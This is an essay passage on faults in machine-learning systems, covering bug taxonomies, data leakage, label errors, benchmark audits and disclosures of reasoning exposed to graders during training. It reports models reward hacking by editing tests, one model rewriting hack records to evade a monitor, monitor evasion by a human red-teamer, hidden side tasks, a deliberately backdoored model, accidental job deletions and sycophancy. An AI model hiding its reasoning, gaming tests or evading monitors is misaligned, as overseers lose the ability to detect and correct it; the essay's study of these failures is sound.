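In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) examined 1,059 items about software built with TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, which are libraries of ready-made parts for neural networks. The items were 477 discussions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and 311 commits and 271 issues and pull requests from GitHub. Only 149 items described a fault specific to deep learning. The rest included ordinary programming errors, faults in the libraries themselves and cases whose cause nobody could trace.

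The team also interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, who supplied another 226 examples. The final taxonomy sorts 375 examples into 92 types in five classes.

| Class | Example | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Wrong labels, missing preprocessing, a badly calculated loss | Interviews, by four to one |
| Model | Too many or too few layers | Interviews |
| Tensors and inputs | An array of numbers with the wrong dimensions | Public reports, by two to one |
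| GPU usage | A reference to the wrong processor | Public reports, with one exception |
| API | A library function used in a way its makers did not intend | Public reports only |

About twelve hours of interviews therefore produced three fifths of the examples, and these differed in kind from the faults in the public reports. The most common fault in the public reports was an array of the wrong shape, which often stops the program with an error message that a developer can paste into a forum. Interviewees mentioned a lack of training data 14 times and wrong labels 12 times, while the public reports contained one example across both categories. One interviewee had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order and recalled, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did."

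Another 21 developers then rated the categories. Of these, 95% were familiar with problems with training data. Among those who rated these problems, 61% called them critical and 78% said they took a lot of effort to identify and fix. Wrong array shapes were familiar to 67% of the developers, but 71% of the effort ratings for them were low. A survey of only forums and code would have overrepresented the faults that are easiest to fix.

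In 2019, a code change reversed the reward in an OpenAI project. This fault would belong in the training class, as a wrongly calculated objective. The project's labelling instructions, which didn't penalise copying, would belong there too, although that fault began with a decision about what to ask labellers.

### How many faults are silent

Jahan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks*, studied faults in the type of network behind current language models. Attention determines how much each word influences the model's processing of another. The team collected 555 faults reported between 2021 and 2024 in 96 projects, and 292 of them involved attention itself. Of these attention faults, 63.8% had an obvious symptom such as a crash. Another 21.9% were silent, producing wrong output that a developer could detect only by inspecting it, and 14.2%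 were latent, with symptoms that appeared only after long operation or under rare conditions.

The standard formula for attention shows how little it takes to produce a silent fault:

$$\text{attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are arrays that the network calculates from the text, and softmax turns the scores in the bracket into weights that add up to 1. Dividing by the square root of the vectors' length, $d_k$, keeps the scores from growing too large. A program that omits this division still runs, but it weighs the words wrongly. Jahan and colleagues note that the result can look like overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on anything new. A developer who mistakes the fault for overfitting may spend weeks collecting more data instead of adding the missing division.

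The true share of silent faults is probably higher than the survey suggests. The team used only closed GitHub issues, and every report had to contain an error message, some code or a clear description of the fault. A crash provides its own error message, while a silent fault needs someone to become suspicious first. Silent and latent faults together made up 36% of the sample. If developers report crashes and other obvious faults twice as readily as the rest, the real share would be about 53%. (Jahan and colleagues also write that silent and latent symptoms are twice as common in these networks as in older types, but they don't print the share for the 384 older faults they used for comparison.)

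Training a large model also requires software that divides the work among many processors. Two surveys cover faults in the same three frameworks for this, DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examines 308 fault reports that led to a change in the framework's own code. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) excludes reports linked to such a change and examines 849 that mostly concern how people install, configure and use the frameworks.

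Neither survey's categories give an exact count of silent faults. The closest category in Yu and colleagues' list is "incorrect functionality", where the program runs normally but its output is wrong. It was one of the three most common symptoms, along with crashes and failed builds. In one such case, a data loader kept supplying the same prompts. Ma and colleagues' largest category for the training stage, "unexpected performance" (22% of that stage's issues), combines slow runs with numerical instability and incorrect logs.

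Yu and colleagues also describe a fault in the display that a developer would use to notice other faults. When one machine in a Colossal-AI run failed, it did not pass the error on, so the command line kept reporting that every machine was running normally. Developers who trusted this report would have shown automation bias, though they would have had little reason to doubt it.

Looking specifically for silent faults finds more of them. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for checking distributed training, lists 11 known silent faults from the issue pages of Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library. Tests of the latest stable releases then found three more, all of which NVIDIA confirmed. Under their selection rules, Yu and colleagues had included only nine Megatron-LM faults of any kind.

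### A leak in five lines

A silent fault can be even harder to notice in an evaluation than in training, because it may produce the result the developer hoped for. In data leakage, the model trains on information that it won't have in real use, often from the test itself. Suppose a developer wants to detect a disease from blood measurements and has records of 900 healthy and 100 ill people. To balance the two groups, she copies each ill person's record until it appears nine times.

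```
records  = load(healthy=900, ill=100)
balanced = repeat_ill_records(records, times=9)   # 900 healthy, 900 ill
train, test = random_split(balanced, 80%, 20%)
model = nearest_neighbour(train)
print(accuracy(model, test))
```

Each line works as intended, but the second and third are in the wrong order, so copies of the same person's record end up in both the training set and the test set.

Suppose the blood measurements are unrelated to the disease, so no model can predict it from them. A nearest-neighbour model gives each new record the label of the most similar record in the training set. For nearly every ill person in the test set, that record is an identical copy, so the model labels nearly all of them correctly. Healthy people in the test set have no copies in the training set, which contains about 720 different healthy people and 100 different ill ones. Their nearest match is therefore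 ill in about 12% of cases, and the model wrongly labels them as ill.

| | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Average accuracy for the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's test | 100% | 12% | 94% |
| New patients | 12% | 12% | 50% |

The program prints about 94%, but the model does no better than chance on new patients. If the developer splits the records first and copies only those in the training set, the test gives the correct figure of about 50%. Normalising the data before the split, by rescaling every value using the average of the whole dataset, is the same kind of fault, but it usually does much less harm because an average contains little information about any one person.

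*Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* reimplemented the methods of five papers on rating image and video quality, mostly from the original author's code, and found performance far below the published figures. Reintroducing the suspected data leakage reproduced the published scores for four of the five.

### Leakage across the sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields in which researchers had documented data leakage in their own disciplines. Together, the reviews identified 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan present this total as a lower bound because the reviews used different terms and methods. We can't turn it into an error rate because there is no consistent count of the papers checked.

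They distinguish eight types of leakage. Four involve failing to keep training and test data separate: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, using both to choose the model's inputs, and leaving duplicates in the data. A fifth is using an input that gives away the answer. For example, the inputs one study used to predict high blood pressure included whether the patient was taking drugs for it.

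In the last three types, the test set doesn't represent the cases the researchers make claims about. The test data may be older than the training data, include patients who are also in the training data, or leave out difficult cases. A study of autism, for example, excluded borderline diagnoses, which are often the hardest to make. No program can reliably detect this last type from the code alone, because that requires knowing what the researchers want to claim.

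Kapoor and Narayanan also checked research on civil war prediction, where political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperform logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. They found 124 papers in a search, of which 12 predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and came with complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only ones that claimed complex models were superior. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their advantage shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

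In one paper, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together. In two other papers, researchers wrongly reused a dataset whose missing values someone had already filled in. Those two cases show how a fault can reach researchers who did not introduce it. This was only a conjecture for OpenAI's GPT-2 project.

The civil-war papers don't establish that the researchers stopped checking once they saw a result they liked. Leakage raises scores, so papers that report surprisingly high scores would contain more leaks even if every team had checked its work equally carefully. The experiment with World Bank applicants tested the psychological explanation directly and found only weak evidence for it.

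Correcting the leaks would still have left doubt about these models. Nine of the 12 papers reported no significance test or margin of error when comparing models. One paper had only 11 outbreaks of civil war in its test data. Its model's reported score was 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than any of the four it was supposed to beat.

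### Wrong answers in the test data

A team can split its data properly and still get a misleading score if the labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated the share of wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Rechecking every label by hand would have been too expensive, so they first used a model to flag the labels that seemed most likely to be wrong. They then had five paid workers review each flagged example, or a random sample of the flagged examples for the two largest datasets, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

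On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. That implies an error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten test sets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (quick sketches). The errors found included 2,916 in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, or 5.8% of the 50,000 images commonly used to test models on it.

These rates are lower bounds because nobody rechecked the labels that the model did not flag. But they also include more than clear mislabelling. The workers agreed on a better label for only 1,428 of the ImageNet errors. For the rest, they thought both suggested labels applied, thought neither did, or could not agree. Asking for a single label is a mistake when two are reasonable, and the original labeller may have made no error in choosing one of them.

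Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, another set of images. On the mislabelled images alone, however, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. They had apparently learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. A developer who looked only at the usual test score would have credited the larger models for repeating those mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if mislabelled examples became 6% more prevalent in ImageNet, a small model, ResNet-18, would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

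Data problems can also stay hidden until long after the person who caused them has moved on to other work. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, who interviewed people building AI for high-stakes uses, use the term "data cascades" for neglected data problems whose effects build up and appear late. This helps explain why the developers in Humbatova and colleagues' survey rated training data as so much harder to fix than a wrong array shape. A shape error appears at or near the line that caused it, while a labelling error may only show up months later, when the model performs badly for some users.

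### Audits of benchmarks in 2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which developers compare models. Few people can check the answers to very hard problems, so errors may go unnoticed for longer. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. That percentage doesn't measure how many of the errors had changed a model's score.

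In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks models to solve 500 real programming problems and runs tests on each solution. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, and the audit does not show how many of the 362 problems OpenAI did not examine were also flawed.

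It makes sense to look for flaws of this kind among the problems that models fail, because these flaws cause a growing share of failures as models improve. Suppose the tests for five problems out of 100 reject every correct solution. They cause five of the 40 failures of a model that solves 60 problems, but five of the seven failures of a model that solves 93. At that level, the difference between two leading models' scores may depend mostly on how their solutions happen to fit faulty tests.

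In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, were broken. The 59.4% figure came only from problems that models tend to fail, so the two rates can't be compared directly unless the SWE-bench Pro audit was limited in the same way.

Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look worse than it is, whereas leakage makes it look better. Which error is more harmful to safety depends on what the test is for. A score that is too high is more worrying for a filter that is supposed to block dangerous requests. If developers are testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a score that is too low is worse, because they may release a model that is more capable than they think. A benchmark can contain both kinds of flaw: OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in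 training. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

### What the developer knew

Using these surveys as proof that human error causes faults in AI systems would be circular. De Vita and colleagues report that Humbatova and colleagues define a deep-learning fault as one caused by a human mistake during development or training. The definition is reasonable, but it makes the human cause an assumption of the taxonomy rather than a finding.

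We can also seldom tell from the surveys whether a fault came from a slip, a lapse or a mistake. The developer with the blood measurements may have pasted two lines in the wrong order, forgotten a rule she knows, or never learned that the order matters. All three would produce the same five lines of code. In Colossal-AI, someone set the default size of a communication buffer to 12T, and developers later changed it to 12 MB. That looks like a slip with the unit, but the person could equally have misunderstood what the number meant.

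Some reports contain clues to the cause. Ma and colleagues attribute about ten of the 79 problems with communication between processors to poor understanding or documentation. In one of them, the developer made a mistake in Reason's sense by assuming that a setting was always a whole number, although the documentation allowed other formats.

Code comments are another source. *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies for evidence of inefficient algorithms that developers knowingly accept to save time now, even though they create more work later. A comment such as "TODO: optimise this algorithm" shows that the developer knew about the weakness, which rules out a slip or a lapse. An earlier study of seven frameworks, cited in the survey, found that such algorithms made up between 5.6% and 20.7% of the shortcomings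 that developers had admitted in comments.

Developers don't comment on faults they haven't noticed, so this evidence is missing for the most dangerous faults. Asking the developer might help, but only soon after the mistake. The faults that Eyolfson and colleagues traced in Linux lasted more than a year on average, and few people could remember after that long how they had slept the night before they made a mistake.

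## Reports of training errors that exposed models' reasoning to graders

AI companies can find faults in their own training that a survey of public code would miss. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that errors had exposed their models' chain of thought, or written reasoning, to graders during parts of reinforcement learning. The errors did not disrupt training, and they affected several models before anyone noticed.

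### Why developers hide the reasoning from the grader

Suppose a model has to fix a program and gets a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests. An honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, but the model could also edit the tests so that they always pass. A grader that reads the model's reasoning gives a reward of 0 whenever the model writes that it will edit the tests.

| What the model does | Average reward if the grader sees only the result | Average reward if the grader also reads the reasoning |
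|---|---|---|
| Tries to repair the program | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Edits the tests and writes that it will | 1 | 0 |
| Edits the tests without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

A grader that checks only whether code passes tests can reward cheating, but a developer who reads the model's reasoning can notice the cheating and fix the tests. If the grader also penalises cheating it sees in the reasoning, it rewards the model for hiding the cheating, and the model may learn to leave out whatever is penalised. The penalty could instead make the model honest, particularly if the model can't cheat without first working out how in writing.

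Developers lose a useful warning if the model stops mentioning such plans. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (CoT means chain of thought), researchers had GPT-4o, an older model, read the reasoning of the company's most advanced model during training. GPT-4o caught reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developers did not intend, much better than a monitor given only actions and outputs.

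Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model rewrote records of reward hacking to make them harder for Anthropic's training monitor to detect. The monitor reliably caught the original versions. After one rewrite, it still flagged every hack often enough to count as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistic because it doesn't train models against the monitor, but a grader that accidentally sees a model's reasoning could create similar pressure.

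### Anthropic's disclosures

The first known case at Anthropic involved Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk that this model would sabotage the company's work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice a misunderstanding among its staff about how training might make reasoning harder to monitor.

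Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* later reconstructed the sequence. It says Opus 4's reasoning was exposed apparently because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid exposing it. If so, rereading the code might have revealed nothing wrong, because the code could have done what its programmer intended.

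By December 2025, Anthropic had added a paragraph to the system card for Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model and its tests, to clarify that it had "continued" its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). The word "continued" is hard to reconcile with how Opus 4 was trained, unless the practice began after that model.

A small technical error then exposed some of the reasoning of the next model, Opus 4.6. Redwood Research says the error affected less than 0.01% of samples, but these were concentrated near the end of training, where it thinks they could still have influenced the model's behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 nevertheless stated that the company did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way.

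Two months later, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. It had exposed the chain of thought to reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, or attempts at a task. The error affected only office work, tasks using a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which are graders like those OpenAI trained on human choices in 2019.

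The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the February statement was at least partly wrong. The April report repeats that statement almost word for word, but now says Anthropic does not "generally" train models this way. Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, although Redwood's later review of OpenAI applies it to all three models.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model solved them just as well, so the original wording probably contained no hidden information that was useful to it. That test can't show whether the model had learned to leave things out of its reasoning.

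In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6's training, but that model had no comparable success, so the error alone probably doesn't explain the rise. We don't know how much of Opus 4.6's training it affected, though, and Mythos Preview is also more capable.

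Some pressure on Claude models to leave harmful content out of their reasoning predates these errors. Early in training, each model learns from reasoning written by earlier Claude models, and some models in that lineage had an incentive to omit such content. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive it knows of. Any habit of omission that Mythos Preview learned from the 8% could pass to its successors in the same way.

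After the April disclosure, Anthropic published another risk report on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to a summary by the investment platform Webull, reasoning leaked into the reward in an estimated 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic calls this a lower bound and wants new controls to bring the share below 0.1%. It is unclear from the summary whether this was the April error or a different one.

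The August report also disclosed a fault in Mythos 5's training data that taught the model to engage in some undesirable behaviours it was only supposed to learn to flag. OpenAI's reversed reward in 2019 had also trained a model towards something its developers wanted it to reject, but Mythos 5's developers caught the problem during training.

New safeguards can create the same exposure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors some of the company's training environments. Anthropic had to modify the classifier so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

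### Other errors in the April report

Anthropic writes that it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It doesn't list them in one place, and some of the weaknesses it describes are known gaps rather than errors.

Before training, Anthropic checks its environments for rewards that contradict the instructions or that a model could earn by cheating. The check found many problems but missed others, and Mythos Preview trained on some of the faulty environments. Anthropic hasn't measured how many faults the check misses. Early versions of the model sometimes acted recklessly to get around obstacles, and Anthropic thinks badly built environments may have contributed. Anthropic did not know how risky the model was when the company first used it internally.

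Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also had weaknesses. One model flags suspicious actions, then a second stage discards about 95% of the flags and passes the most serious cases to researchers. Twice, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second passed neither to researchers. Anthropic regularly changed the second stage's filters without testing whether the changes made it miss more of the serious cases. A METR employee also spent three weeks trying to evade the monitors, and the best strategy they found escaped detection almost every time.

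Anthropic tested its evaluation methods on a model it had deliberately trained to put bugs into code. The company's alignment audit missed the model, which misbehaved only after using the same memory file in several sessions, a condition the audit did not reproduce. Monitoring did detect it. The isolated environments in which models run code during training and tests were also sometimes misconfigured, and a model as capable as Mythos Preview might have been able to escape from them.

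### OpenAI's scan of earlier training

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of error. It had scanned past training runs with a system it built to detect automatically whether a grader can read a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which assesses the disclosure, lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant among the models involved. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (records of complete attempts at a task).

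In its earlier post on Anthropic, Redwood Research had applauded OpenAI for apparently avoiding this error. OpenAI's models seemed willing to write down their intent to misbehave, and Redwood had heard that staff were putting a lot of effort into protecting the reasoning. Both may well have been true, but neither could rule out a fault that affected 1.5% of trajectories. Developers found this fault when they built a tool to look for it, as with the silent faults that TTrace found in NVIDIA's software.

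OpenAI then tested whether the exposure had reduced monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the reasoning can detect what the model is doing. It checked whether seeing the reasoning changed the rewards the grader gave, and found no easily measured effect. It also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant.

OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected. This is better evidence than a steady score during a single run, because other changes in training could hide a small drop. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

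OpenAI also described experiments that deliberately showed a grader the model's reasoning. All but one exposed more samples than the training of any affected model OpenAI had released, yet the measured properties of the reasoning did not change. So some exposure evidently doesn't ruin a model's reasoning, at least in the respects OpenAI tested.

### Effects too small for the tests

Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI and writes that the evidence removes 80% of the concern the exposure would otherwise have added. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too rare for OpenAI's tests to detect.

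One limit of OpenAI's comparison of graders is that it could miss a small effect of seeing the reasoning. The grader that saw the reasoning agreed with "blind" graders, which did not see it, about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. If changing the prompt alters 3% of the scores, for example, the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect.

The reviewer describes how a rare effect could still matter. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The model might stop mentioning the goal but still have it. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so the monitorability score might not change.

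The review miscalculates the share of all trajectories affected in this case. It multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gets 0.00015, but the correct figure is 0.000015. If the training run involved ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), as the reviewer guesses, about 150 million tokens would be affected, not 1.5 billion. That still sounds like a lot of training, but it is a tenth of the review's estimate, which weakens the argument on this point.

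We can use the earlier formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to see how the share of exposed episodes might matter. Let $q$ be that share, $p$ the reward a model loses when the grader sees a certain remark, and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. If nothing else about the remark affects the reward and the model behaves the same way in every environment, training moves it towards

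$$\frac{\text{odds of making the remark after training}}{\text{odds before training}} = e^{-qp/\beta}$$

With $p = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, exposing 8% of episodes would cut the odds by 55%, exposing 1.5% would cut them by 14%, and exposing 0.01% would cut them by only 0.1%. These results depend heavily on $\beta$. If it were 0.01, exposing 1.5% of episodes would cut the odds by 78%, so a small share of episodes isn't reassuring by itself. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for either company's models, and a model could also learn to stay silent only in the affected environments.

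The reviewer puts the chance that OpenAI's models learned to suppress power-seeking goals or other worrying thoughts at about 3%. OpenAI staff told him they thought the rare-effect scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Knowing the scale of the training would help settle the question, but that information is commercially sensitive. Readers who trust OpenAI to have reported fairly can find its case reasonable, but Redwood Research calls it "absolutely not convincing" for anyone who suspects selective reporting. OpenAI shared a draft before publication and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions.

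Even in the bad scenario, the reviewer thinks the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. But developers would lose earlier evidence that the model had bad goals, and a later model might learn from the first model's outputs without anyone having seen that evidence.

### What caused the exposures

Little is publicly known about what caused these errors, and neither company blames fatigue. Anthropic mentions a misunderstanding in connection with Opus 4 and a "technical error" for the later models, but it doesn't describe the faulty code or how it came to be written, so we can't tell whether the later errors began as slips, lapses or mistakes.

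Redwood Research's explanation for Anthropic's errors, which it labels wild speculation, is that many groups may have been building training environments in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking them all. Any of these environments could expose the reasoning by accident. Such an arrangement would be what James Reason calls a latent condition.

The exposure affected three different kinds of task, which is consistent with this explanation but also with a single fault in code they shared. Anthropic does refer to one technical error. If a shared fault was the cause, it might be more useful to ask why no test of that code caught it.

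Redwood thinks that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, for example by inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders received. But Redwood acknowledges that the inspector would have needed to know that exposed reasoning was a fault, and the misunderstanding over Opus 4 suggests that this was not always clear. Still, graders received reasoning from several successive models, which points to a weakness in the process more than to one careless engineer.

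### How serious the errors are

Anthropic does not believe that the errors it found pose significant safety risks at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but says they reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Redwood Research disagrees with Anthropic mainly about urgency. It also regards the present harm as small, but warns that such errors "could be fatal" in later, riskier deployments.

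Redwood argues that companies will rely on tests to decide whether more powerful models are safe, and that those tests can mislead if training has accidentally optimised against them. It also expects such errors to become more common as companies hand more development work to AI systems. Those systems mostly learn to do well on what is checked during training, so they might miss a fault that no check covers.

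Redwood does not treat the exposures as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Its reason, which is only partly right, is that Anthropic currently relies little on readable reasoning in its risk assessment. Anthropic does say that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intent in general. But its monitors read the reasoning, and it argues in the risk assessment that a model trying to copy itself to an outside server would probably reveal the plan there. That argument would be weaker if training taught the model to omit such plans.

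Hiding reasoning from graders would also solve only part of the problem. Redwood Research notes that a model can carry habits over from its graded answers to its reasoning, or inherit them from earlier models. In the post on Anthropic, one of Redwood's researchers guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but that the accidental exposures are not the main cause. He suspects that Claude models don't distinguish clearly between reasoning and answers, so training on the answers affects both.

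Anthropic had a more capable model within about three months of calling its standard of rigour insufficient for such models. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes an internal system, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and is covered by Anthropic's August report, which runs up to 15 July. According to The Next Web, the August report also raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

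## Reports of faulty configurations and release decisions

Developers can also make errors after training, when they set up the servers that run a model, decide whether to release an update, or prepare a test environment. Several AI companies have published accounts of such errors, which engineers call postmortems, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when graders accidentally read their models' reasoning. Postmortems are usually better evidence of what the error was than of why someone made it.

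### Three faults in the servers running Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three faults that overlapped in time.

The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, two days later. Engineers fixed the routing on 4 September, but installing the fix on every platform took another two weeks.

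On 25 August someone also misconfigured a group of servers, which caused stray Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers. Engineers reversed that change on 2 September. Anthropic doesn't say how either fault arose.

The remaining fault arose when engineers removed a workaround. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks at random from the most likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that this program sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added code to work around the problem. In August 2025, they thought they had found the cause. Parts of the calculation stored numbers at different levels of precision, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable. (Probabilities of 0.300 and 0.301, for example, round to the same value in the 16-bit format that Claude uses, but stay distinct in 32 bits.) The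 engineers rewrote the code to fix this and removed the workaround.

However, the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely tokens. Under some conditions, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Removing the workaround was a mistake in Reason's sense, because the engineers were wrong about the cause. Anthropic rolled back the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

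Anthropic normally tests changes on benchmarks, has engineers spot-check the answers, and releases to a small group first. It admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 questions, and a misrouted request is 20 percentage points more likely to get a wrong answer. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score drops by 0.16 points, but the difference between two test runs has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Detecting the drop reliably would take roughly half a million questions per run. Even in the worst hour, the drop would have been only 3.2 points, which could easily be chance.

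Users noticed the faults anyway, but their reports were hard to interpret because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working set-ups from broken ones, and it promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the shortcut with an exact method. A check for a specific symptom can catch a fault that an average score misses, but only if someone has anticipated that symptom.

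### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developers had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when they tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

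Testing each change separately can miss this. In a made-up example, the main reward lowers a flattering answer's score by 1 point, and each of three changes raises it by 0.4. With any one change, the net effect is still a 0.6-point penalty, but with all three it is a 0.2-point gain. To catch this, the developers would have to test the three changes together and check specifically for flattery.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but its release checks included no test for sycophancy. The general evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

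This was a mistake of judgement, not a slip or a lapse. The favourable numbers were also less independent than they may have looked, because users' approval was part of the training reward and then counted in the trial as evidence that training had worked. If people rate flattery highly, as Cheng and colleagues found, both measures share the same error. The labellers who preferred GPT-2's copied summaries in 2019 had misled OpenAI in much the same way.

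OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the fault lasted about five days. OpenAI says it will now treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and other metrics look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional trial phase for some updates.

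### Old instructions in Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it answers posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it published antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that fed into Grok brought a set of deprecated instructions back into use. (Developers call something deprecated when they have marked it as no longer for use.)

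The instructions included lines telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to be engaging. xAI noticed the posts the next morning and found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions.

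In the quoted statement, xAI doesn't say who made the update, whether anyone tested it, or why a test would have missed such a conspicuous failure. Someone may have merged an old file by accident (a slip), forgotten to delete it (a lapse) or wrongly believed it was inactive (a mistake). Someone must also have written those lines deliberately, and xAI doesn't explain what that person expected them to do.

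The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI called the behavior an isolated incident and blamed Grok's instructions rather than the model. But xAI had already had trouble with the instructions in February, when users found a line telling the chatbot to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's chief engineer, attributed the line to a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Reason calls this the person approach, and an investigator following Reason would ask how the line got into the product. Babuschkin also said the system was working as it should, since users could read the instructions and object, but that check works only after release.

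### An open connection in security tests

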